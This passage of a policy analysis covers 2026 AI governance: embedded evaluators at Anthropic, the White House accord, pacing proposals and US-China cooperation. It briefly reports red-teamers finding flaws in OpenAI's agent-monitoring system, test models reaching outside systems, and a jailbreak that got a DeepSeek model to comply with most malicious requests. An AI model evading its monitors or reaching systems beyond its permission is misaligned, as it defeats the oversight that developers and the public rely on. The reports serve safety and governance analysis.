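Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

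On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier companies, have other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on an evaluation's results. Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business. Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, are looser on this point. They rule out shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, but would let a very large firm like Accenture do other business with the company it evaluates.

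| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Anthropic | None, but free use of its models | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Other business with Anthropic | Safety research and reviews | Largest user of Claude Code |
| Access and right to publish | Employee-like access, no veto | More limited so far |
| Main weakness | Personal ties and small staff | Commercial ties |

Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, because Arthur Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron and had a lot to lose by upsetting it. Accenture's experts may still find faults that Anthropic can fix, but rivals deciding whether to slow down should give little weight to Accenture's assurances.

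Anthropic conceded much of this in the announcement, saying that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund and that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent. A self-interested leader would probably not have mentioned the weakness. But Anthropic and the other large developers could set up a pooled fund themselves, without waiting for a law, and let an independent board choose who inspects each of them.

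Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation, has also suggested pooled industry funding. His auditing institute, AVERI, took no payment for a recent audit of Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that AVERI refuses money from frontier companies but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AVERI therefore depends partly on the companies, as METR does.

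A pooled fund would also help with appointments. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and SE Gyges notes that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. Until a law changes this, Anthropic could appoint METR for a fixed term and promise to publish its reasons if it ends the appointment early.

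### What the companies had done by November

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Its home page also lists an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. Outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on Anthropic to judge the first reason in Amodei's September essay.

OpenAI has also given outsiders access, but for a shorter time. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities and published an account on 22 October. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing that, since a self-interested company would rather keep such flaws private. Still, Anthropic had permitted a similar three-week exercise by March, months before it promised embedded evaluators.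 A short visit also cannot show whether a company keeps its promises for the rest of the year.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test and audit them.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside frontier companies.
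- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Governments would be able to pace the frontier by blocking training that was too risky.

Such a law would address SE Gyges' complaint that a company can dismiss its inspectors whenever it likes. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

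Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds in the essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is even weaker than the ones Anthropic withdrew in February, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe and sets no test that could prove them wrong. Amodei also listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the five principles and hoped to "formalize" them over time, but rivals have little reason to rely on these steps until Anthropic does so.

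Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported. The charge fits the compulsory audits and evaluators better than it fits the waiting period. Audits and evaluators would burden a small frontier developer more than Anthropic, unless the law exempted the smaller company or a public fund paid. The waiting period would not lengthen Anthropic's lead over any company the rule covered. If a rival is four months behind Anthropic and each has to wait 90 days when it reaches a given level, the rival is still four months behind after both have waited.

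However, Anthropic would lose up to three months at every such step to developers outside the law's reach, including those in China. A purely self-interested leader would want to avoid that loss, or at least make sure foreign rivals suffered a similar one. Amodei has long wanted to restrict China's supply of advanced chips, and a critic could see the waiting period and the chip restrictions as parts of one commercial strategy. That explanation would be much harder to believe if Congress refused tighter chip controls and Amodei still supported the waiting period.

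## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary safety promises. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.) Amodei signed for Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had resisted his call to slow down, also signed. The other company signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

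### Four layers of control

Each company promised to do four things:

- Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
- Put an independent committee of its board in charge of receiving the reports and getting problems fixed.

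The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The promise about hacking followed a series of accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models being tested reached outside systems. Anthropic had reported four.

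Banks and other regulated businesses have long used this arrangement of controls, internal checks, outside checks and board oversight. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that it may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, and that it rests on the sound principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The 2023 White House commitments included outside testing of models, but not an outside check on whether a company's safeguards and monitoring work.

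The accord leaves out much of what would make such a check reliable. According to National Law Review, it has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance, no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results. The original text also had no deadlines. The accord doesn't give the auditor or the board committee the power to stop a release, so a company could learn of a serious fault, release the model anyway and still claim to be fixing it. The committee's independence also varies by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who sit on it.

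Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A disaster could indeed ruin the company responsible, but the accord gives the companies no way to police one another, because each chooses its own auditor, who reports to that company's board.

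Industries often keep voluntary promises because they fear stricter government rules if they don't, and Trump largely removed that fear. Earlier on the day of the signing, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he had repeatedly called warnings about the technology a "hoax", and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that he had ruled out federal regulation. He also had little interest in working with China, although the two countries had agreed a week earlier on a channel for handling AI incidents. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, saying that the United States was leading.

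### The stronger plan that failed

During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed on a much stronger scheme. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, Amodei sotto pressione alla Casa Bianca sui rischi IA* describes it as a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, says the AI version would have tested advanced models for security risks before release and that some senior administration officials supported it.

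Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk warned Trump that such a body would give the leading developers too much power. Zuckerberg did so in a phone call in mid-August. David Sacks proposed something looser, modelled on the film industry's trade association. Musk preferred that idea, and the FINRA plan went no further.

The objection had some merit, because the three companies behind the plan sold the best closed models and could have designed tests that a downloadable model had little chance of passing. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve FINRA's rules, and the plan's opponents could have asked for the same supervision.

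About a month later, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, and their conversation about AI regulation led to the accord, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win them over. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) first reported the story. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed it to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text (Stan, *‘This is a start’*, 2026).

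Many more executives attended the White House lunch than signed the accord. Hindustan Times names Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir among those who attended without signing. AMD and Palantir are not frontier developers, so the promises would have meant little for them. It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. Both train their own large models and signed the 2023, Seoul and European commitments, so they can't object to voluntary promises in general.

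### Breadth against depth

The six signatories had been arguing in public since July about open weights, mandatory testing and the pace of development. They could all sign the accord because it does not mention pacing. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, and the accord covers only part of the first two.

| Amodei's step | What the accord includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | An independent auditor or evaluator at each company | Lasting, employee-like access and a right to publish |
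| Coordination among democracies | Regular meetings of six American companies to set standards | Limits on the pace of progress, and other countries |
| Global coordination | Nothing | Agreements with authoritarian governments |

An agreement that every developer must sign can be only as strict as the least willing developer will accept. Suppose five developers would accept waits of up to 90, 60, 45, 0 and 0 days before using a new model to help build the next. All five would sign only an agreement that required no wait. The first three could agree on 45 days, but the other two would then gain 45 days on them with each new model.

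Pacing therefore needs broad participation much more than audits do, since a company that lets an auditor look for faults ends up with safer models even if no rival does the same. The accord secured broad participation in audits, which could have worked without it. That participation still helps, because audits take time and money, and no company loses ground to its rivals if all of them do audits. A later agreement on pacing would also need outsiders in every company to verify it, and Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk have now accepted the principle of outside checks.

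Antitrust risk was also a reason to say nothing about pacing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI. The firm thinks even the regular meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns.

After the lunch, the public unity gave way to disagreement when a smaller group met in the Roosevelt Room. Huang and others asked Amodei why his public statements about what AI could do were so alarming. Amodei replied that the industry owed people honesty about both the capabilities and the risks. Zuckerberg said the best answer was for the whole industry to follow the new principles. Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026) and Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the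 White House* (2026) both attribute this account to the Wall Street Journal.

Amodei did not oversell the accord. He said at the White House that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but he also told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Signing a weak accord did not stop him from proposing legislation in November that went far beyond it, though it did give opponents of legislation a voluntary alternative to point to.

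The day before the signing, OpenAI went beyond what the accord required by halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman, who did not sign the accord, said on television that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Halting a rollout delays revenue, so rivals could learn more from it than from Brockman's signature. But they could not tell how long OpenAI would hold the model back if a competitor released something similar.

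### Meta's position

For several years, Meta was the best-known Western company to publish the weights of its most capable models. It released Llama 2 for commercial use in 2023. In July 2024 it published a version of Llama 3.1 that it considered comparable to the best closed models. In an accompanying essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

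Meta's newest models, the Muse family, were closed until August 2026, when it began to publish some of their weights. An open-model developer releases the weights of its main models, so Meta had stopped being one by early summer and had partly become one again by September.

The accord did not force Meta to choose, because none of its four layers deals with published weights. A developer cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded, so a strict reading of the promise to fix any problem would require the developer to find problems before publishing the weights. On a looser reading, Meta could publish first and leave any remaining problems to users.

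Zuckerberg probably had some reasons for drafting the accord that he would readily defend. He has said that centralised control of AI worries him more than the other risks people discuss, and the accord provides for audits without creating a central body to decide which models may be released. Meta had also had an accident of its own that summer. Zuckerberg called the text "a start" and expected more to follow.

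But Meta also gained a lot while giving up very little. It helped stop a regulator it opposed, and a month later wrote the text that took the regulator's place. A company that only wanted to look responsible would gladly have done the same. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reports that Meta has been far more aggressive than many of its counterparts in seeking influence in Washington. Drafting a pact for the president to sign would also have served that purpose.

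Meta signed mainly as the owner of closed frontier models. Its interest in open weights shows more clearly in the accord's lack of a body to test models before release. Such testing would have been hardest on open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a company that depends on publishing weights would accept limits on doing so. Meta could provide better evidence by having its outside auditor examine the next Muse model before releasing the weights, and by delaying the release if the auditor objects.

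### Nvidia's position

Nvidia is more clearly an open-model developer. It publishes the weights of its main models, the Nemotron family, along with much of the data used to train them. But it earns most of its money from chips, and its models are less capable than the best closed ones. The accord is about companies "training and deploying frontier models", so Nvidia could argue that most of the accord's terms do not apply to its work.

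Nvidia's signature therefore committed it to very little, and the terms suited its business. A slowdown could reduce demand for its chips, while audits would not. Signing was also consistent with Huang's views. He has long said that each company is responsible for making its own products safe, and the accord opens with the same point.

Huang's support mattered mostly because Trump listened to him. Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance* reports that Huang helped persuade the president to act against state AI laws in late 2025. Even an accord this mild might have failed if Huang had opposed it.

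### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industry schemes show how such promises can turn out. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to accept principles and codes on safety and pollution. In the early years they reported on their own progress, and nobody outside the industry verified it.

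In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the federal government's inventory of toxic releases to follow several thousand plants from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their sector's norm were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

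King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The association had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving others to follow them. They compared companies that chose to join with companies that did not, and the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. The programme has since added outside certification.

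US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, inspect every plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the operators at their annual meeting, and none of them wants to have the lowest-graded plant.

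Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes a case in which embarrassment was not enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the top executives left. American plants became much more reliable in the years after INPO began, although stricter federal regulation makes it hard to say how much INPO contributed.

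| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 100 competing companies | All US nuclear operators, few of them direct competitors at first | Six fierce competitors |
| Who checks | Each company | One shared institute | An auditor at each company |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | The other chief executives | The company's own board |
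| Cost of failing | Almost none | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, trouble with the regulator | None in the text |

The accord's most worrying similarity to Responsible Care is that a company can ignore it without penalty. Its outside auditors improve on what the chemical companies had at first. Like INPO, it has a small membership and the personal involvement of chief executives. AI developers also depend on one another's conduct somewhat as nuclear operators do, since OpenAI's accident in July brought new scrutiny to the whole industry.

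Two of INPO's advantages would be hard to copy. Most of its founding members were regional monopolies that lost nothing by sharing what they knew, while an AI developer's rivals could profit from learning how its systems work. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. No federal agency has clear authority to stop a dangerous AI model, and Trump has shown no wish to create one.

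### The first deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista pointed out that the announcement gave it no role in enforcing the accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that after the task force's first meeting that month, Clayton said it had agreed on "a protocol and path" for ensuring the companies implemented the accord. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

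The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met representatives of all six companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the terms. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

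Outsiders will now see some failures, such as a company that announces nothing by the new year, but they will learn less from the companies that comply. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, so it can meet the first deadline without changing anything. Hiring a demanding auditor would be a bigger step for xAI, which got an F in the summer's AI Safety Index. A company could also hire a friendly auditor, because the new terms, as reported, still do not define independence. Crowell & Moring notes that California passed laws in the autumn setting up a process for validating AI auditors. The companies could agree to hire only auditors that pass it.

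There is still no penalty for missing a date. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against a company that misled its customers about an audit. It would be much harder for the commission to act against a company that did nothing. The six companies could create some pressure by having one auditor grade them all on the same safety tests and showing every board all six grades. That would give some substance to Trump's remark about companies policing each other, and they could do it without revealing how their models work.

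## Chinese open-model developers and the distrust of American warnings

All six companies that signed the accord are American. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers that took no part in it, mainly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can switch easily between models. The figure probably overstates China's share of all AI use, because many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

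A coalition without these developers could still improve its members' audits and security, but it could not delay more capable models for long. In July, a common estimate put open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. If the American companies stopped improving their models for a year and the Chinese developers continued at the same rate, the Chinese would catch up within about six months and lead for the rest of the year. They might take longer, because they are short of chips and learn partly from the leading companies' models. But Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

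### Reactions to the September call

The first official response was more about China than safety. Two days after Amodei's 12 September essay argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about it. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). He also called for open and inclusive development. The reported answer took no position on slowing down.

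The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, investigated the American executives' motives in its 18 September article and concluded that they wanted to preserve their market dominance. The head of a Beijing technology institute told the paper that the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Much of the evidence came from Western news reports. Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion had become public the day before the essay, and the company had recently agreed to buy about $80 billion of computing from Lambda and Nscale.

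A state newspaper would have printed this argument whether or not the Americans were sincere, so its appearance there is no evidence either way. The facts behind the argument can be judged separately, and they are mostly the ones American critics had cited. The computing contracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company also needs computing power to serve its existing customers. But they show that Anthropic was not planning to shrink its business.

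Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. "To put it dramatically", he added, Anthropic controlling such AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, and he expects AI to match his work within a year. He regrets this but sees no point in holding back, because other companies' models would advance and end his career anyway. NDTV Profit, summarising Nikkei Asia, reported that he had rejected the idea of pacing. In the translated passages, he made two narrower objections. He opposed slowing down alone, for the same reason that Amodei does, and he opposed trusting Anthropic with the result. A verified agreement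 among all developers would address the first objection but not the second.

The engineer, Liu, wrote the next day that the opinions in his post were personal and that he had not set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was, according to a Korean report for iNews24 (Park, 2026). By 18 September, DeepSeek had neither supported the post nor asked him to remove it.

Most of the comments Zhang found on Chinese technology forums supported Liu, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang worries that the Chinese people who know American researchers best are starting to think those researchers are motivated only by hostility to China. The comments don't reliably show how many developers agree with Liu, because people who dislike a popular post often keep quiet and attacks on American companies carry little risk of censorship. Liu did, however, cut short his remarks on communism because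 he feared the censors.

Chinese developers did not slow down. NDTV Profit reported that they released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. But large models take months to prepare, so many of these must have been nearly finished when Amodei wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models.

### The Chinese case

A Chinese developer can take the danger seriously and still refuse to slow down, because the American companies that ask for restraint also want to keep China behind. In his essay, Amodei supported continued chip export controls and stronger action against distillation, and said that democracies had to maintain their lead. He then proposed bringing China under similar limits on the pace of development. To Beijing, this looks like a request to accept second place permanently and get nothing in return.

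The chip controls make that request especially hard to accept. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that computing power was the company's biggest constraint and that the gap with the United States came mainly from resources, not know-how. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports these remarks from a transcript obtained by Yicai, a state-owned outlet. If Liang is right, a developer that accepted a speed limit while the chip controls remained would give up its main chance of catching up, which is to get more out of each chip.

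In the first section's game, each developer got 4 if both slowed and 2 if both raced, but those payoffs assumed that the two were equals. If slowing together would leave a Chinese developer permanently in second place, and that outcome were worth only 1.5 to it, the developer would reject even a perfectly verified agreement because racing is worth 2. Its refusal would not show whether it believed the warnings.

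Chinese strategists also have a historical reason for caution. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing about nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The distillation accusations add to the resentment. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and US officials have made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chinese developers can reply that distillation is an ordinary technique, as the July letter on open weights also said. They can also reply that the accusers are competitors whose account records nobody else can inspect.

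That reply does not cover fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic's description of them is accurate. The 16 million exchanges are not a trivial amount, either. In January 2025, DeepSeek itself reported that training smaller models on about 800,000 examples written with its R1 model had greatly improved their reasoning. But even proven distillation would show only that a company had broken a rival's terms of service to catch up. It would be weaker evidence about whether the company would keep a safety agreement it had helped write.

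### The American reply

Amodei could answer that wanting a lead and wanting a slowdown are consistent. Someone who fears both uncontrolled AI and an authoritarian government with powerful AI has reason to want a lead, because a developer a year ahead can spend some of that year on safety without being overtaken. On this view, chip controls help make a slowdown possible. Anthropic also opposed a ban on Chinese open models in July, and the waiting period Amodei proposed in November would bind Anthropic first.

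Zhang thinks many Chinese observers underestimate how sincerely Americans hold these beliefs. At a conference in Seoul, she writes, she explained Amodei's reasoning to a well-informed Chinese acquaintance, who could hardly believe it was the whole explanation. She says analysts in Beijing tend to look at balance sheets and polls, so they miss Americans' conviction and the disagreements among them. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic that month, which is hard to explain as part of a plan to hold China back.

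Americans also worry about the safety of Chinese models. Forbes reported in August that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to attack as many as 100 organisations. The agents ran on DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude, so the case supports concern about capable models in general more than about Chinese ones.

The main Chinese objection is that an American lead leaves China behind, even one that Amodei sincerely regards as a safety measure. The essay did not say what China would gain by slowing down. Anthropic could say which chip controls it would support easing in return for independently verified restraint. That would give Chinese developers something to consider, and it would go against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company competes with them.

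### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu was the first of the four to make an international safety promise, when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but by June 2026 the safety framework it had promised was sixteen months late. Its chief executive signed the 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Signing such a statement has few consequences for the signer while nobody is likely to impose the ban. The framework would have obliged the company to say when it would stop, so rivals should give more weight to its absence.

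In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the technology ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and cannot do. Much of this resembles the 2023 White House commitments. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese commitments do not require a company to define an intolerable risk or to stop if a model reaches it.

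China also has a detailed risk framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, similar to the thresholds in the Western frameworks. None of the four developers wrote it, but any developer is free to adopt it. Twelve companies had published their own frameworks by December 2025, and none of them was Chinese.

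Outsiders know little about whether the signatories have kept the alliance's commitments, which carry no penalties for breaking them. The signatories' low grades in the AI Safety Index are only a partial check, because the index relies heavily on what companies publish.

Chinese developers may need voluntary promises less, because the state can order them to act. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has recently demanded security tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. A regulator's power to close a company is a stronger incentive than anything in the alliance's text or California's SB 53. But several ministries share oversight, and China has no specialised agency for testing frontier models. Foreign rivals also cannot see what a developer has told its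 regulator, so even strict enforcement would do little to reassure them.

### A working group on open weights

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, proposed in The Wire China a way for the US and Chinese governments to cooperate without much trust. The governments would start with a technical working group on open-weight models, where experts from both countries, advised by the leading developers, would meet regularly to share concerns and methods. If this went well, they could agree on standards for high-risk open models and, later, on limits for closed ones.

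Loke and Casper chose open weights because researchers anywhere can download a model and check whether it meets a standard, without the developer's permission or special equipment shared between countries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already done this with a DeepSeek model. In September 2025, it reported that the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

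Both countries also have something to lose if a powerful open model is used in an attack, because the public backlash could hurt open developers everywhere. Borders do little to contain open models. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies. In 2025 the Chinese regulator urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank linked to the government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

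Loke and Casper acknowledge that each side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. The Commerce Department, for example, presented the results of the American test of DeepSeek as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Such misuse would be harder if two teams ran the same published tests on the same weights, since each could repeat the other's work.

Inspecting only published weights would also be lopsided, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, while the strongest American models are closed. Inspectors would examine China's best models but only weaker American ones. Chinese officials could reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as the results of safety tests on closed American models.

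Tests on released weights also have technical limits. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software that lets a model use files and run code. Someone may build a better harness or retrain the model after it has passed. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

The proposal's greatest limitation is that inspectors can examine only what a developer has published. Suppose a developer finishes a model in June, uses it privately to speed up its research, and releases it in December. For six months, nobody outside the company can download the weights or find out how capable the model is. By December the developer may have used it to train a much stronger successor. The developer could also publish a weakened version and keep the original. Inspectors could not tell from the released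 weights whether a successor or a stronger original existed, or how much computing power the company was using for its next model.

The pacing agreement that Amodei wants depends on this hidden stage, because it would limit how companies use new models to build the next ones. Liang has said that DeepSeek is likely to keep its most advanced models open, but his statement is not a commitment and doesn't specify how soon after training the company will release them. A working group could therefore help make published models safer, but a pacing agreement would need people or instruments inside the companies and their data centres.

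### Trade pressure in exchange for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib start from the same premise as the Chinese critics, that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" and then drop the threat in exchange for a mutual deal. The most obvious thing to throttle is the supply of advanced chips.

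In the earlier example, a Chinese developer preferred an open race, worth 2, to a deal worth 1.5. Suppose that the government decides on its behalf and sees the payoffs in the same way. Throttling would cut the value of an open race to 0.5. The deal would still be worth 1.5 if Washington kept its side, but nothing if Washington throttled China anyway. Let *t* be the chance that the United States carries out its threat if China refuses, and *q* the chance that it keeps its word if China agrees. China accepts if

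1.5*q* > 0.5*t* + 2(1 − *t*).

If China is certain that the threat will be carried out, *q* only has to exceed 1/3. If it thinks the chance is 50%, *q* has to exceed 0.83. Once *t* falls to 1/3, even complete trust in the American promise is not enough. The plan thus requires China to believe both an American threat and an American promise.

China has good reason to doubt that the United States would carry out a threat that hurt both countries. In 2025 China retaliated so effectively against American tariffs that President Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Washington has also held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a new escalation.

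The promise is no easier to believe. In November the administration tightened chip controls again, this time on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It did so after a public outcry over chip smuggling and over Jensen Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, which led Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive, and the restriction was a response to that outcry. China had done nothing new on AI safety to cause it and could not have prevented it by agreeing to a slower pace. GZERO Media expects Congress to add controls that a president could not easily trade away.

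Trump would also have to want the deal. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A mutual agreement would restrict American companies too. Goldstein and Salib may be right about a later president, but the hidden models would still be a problem. China might sign under pressure and continue in secret, so the inspectors would have to be in place before the United States lifted the threat.

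Offering to ease the chip controls might work better than a threat. If easing them raised the value of a deal to China from 1.5 to 2.5, China would prefer the deal to an open race without any throttling, provided it thought Washington was at least 80% likely to keep its word. More chips would also make cheating more rewarding, which is a risk for the United States. Washington could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

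### The incident hotline

The two governments have made a much smaller agreement, to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They announced it at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

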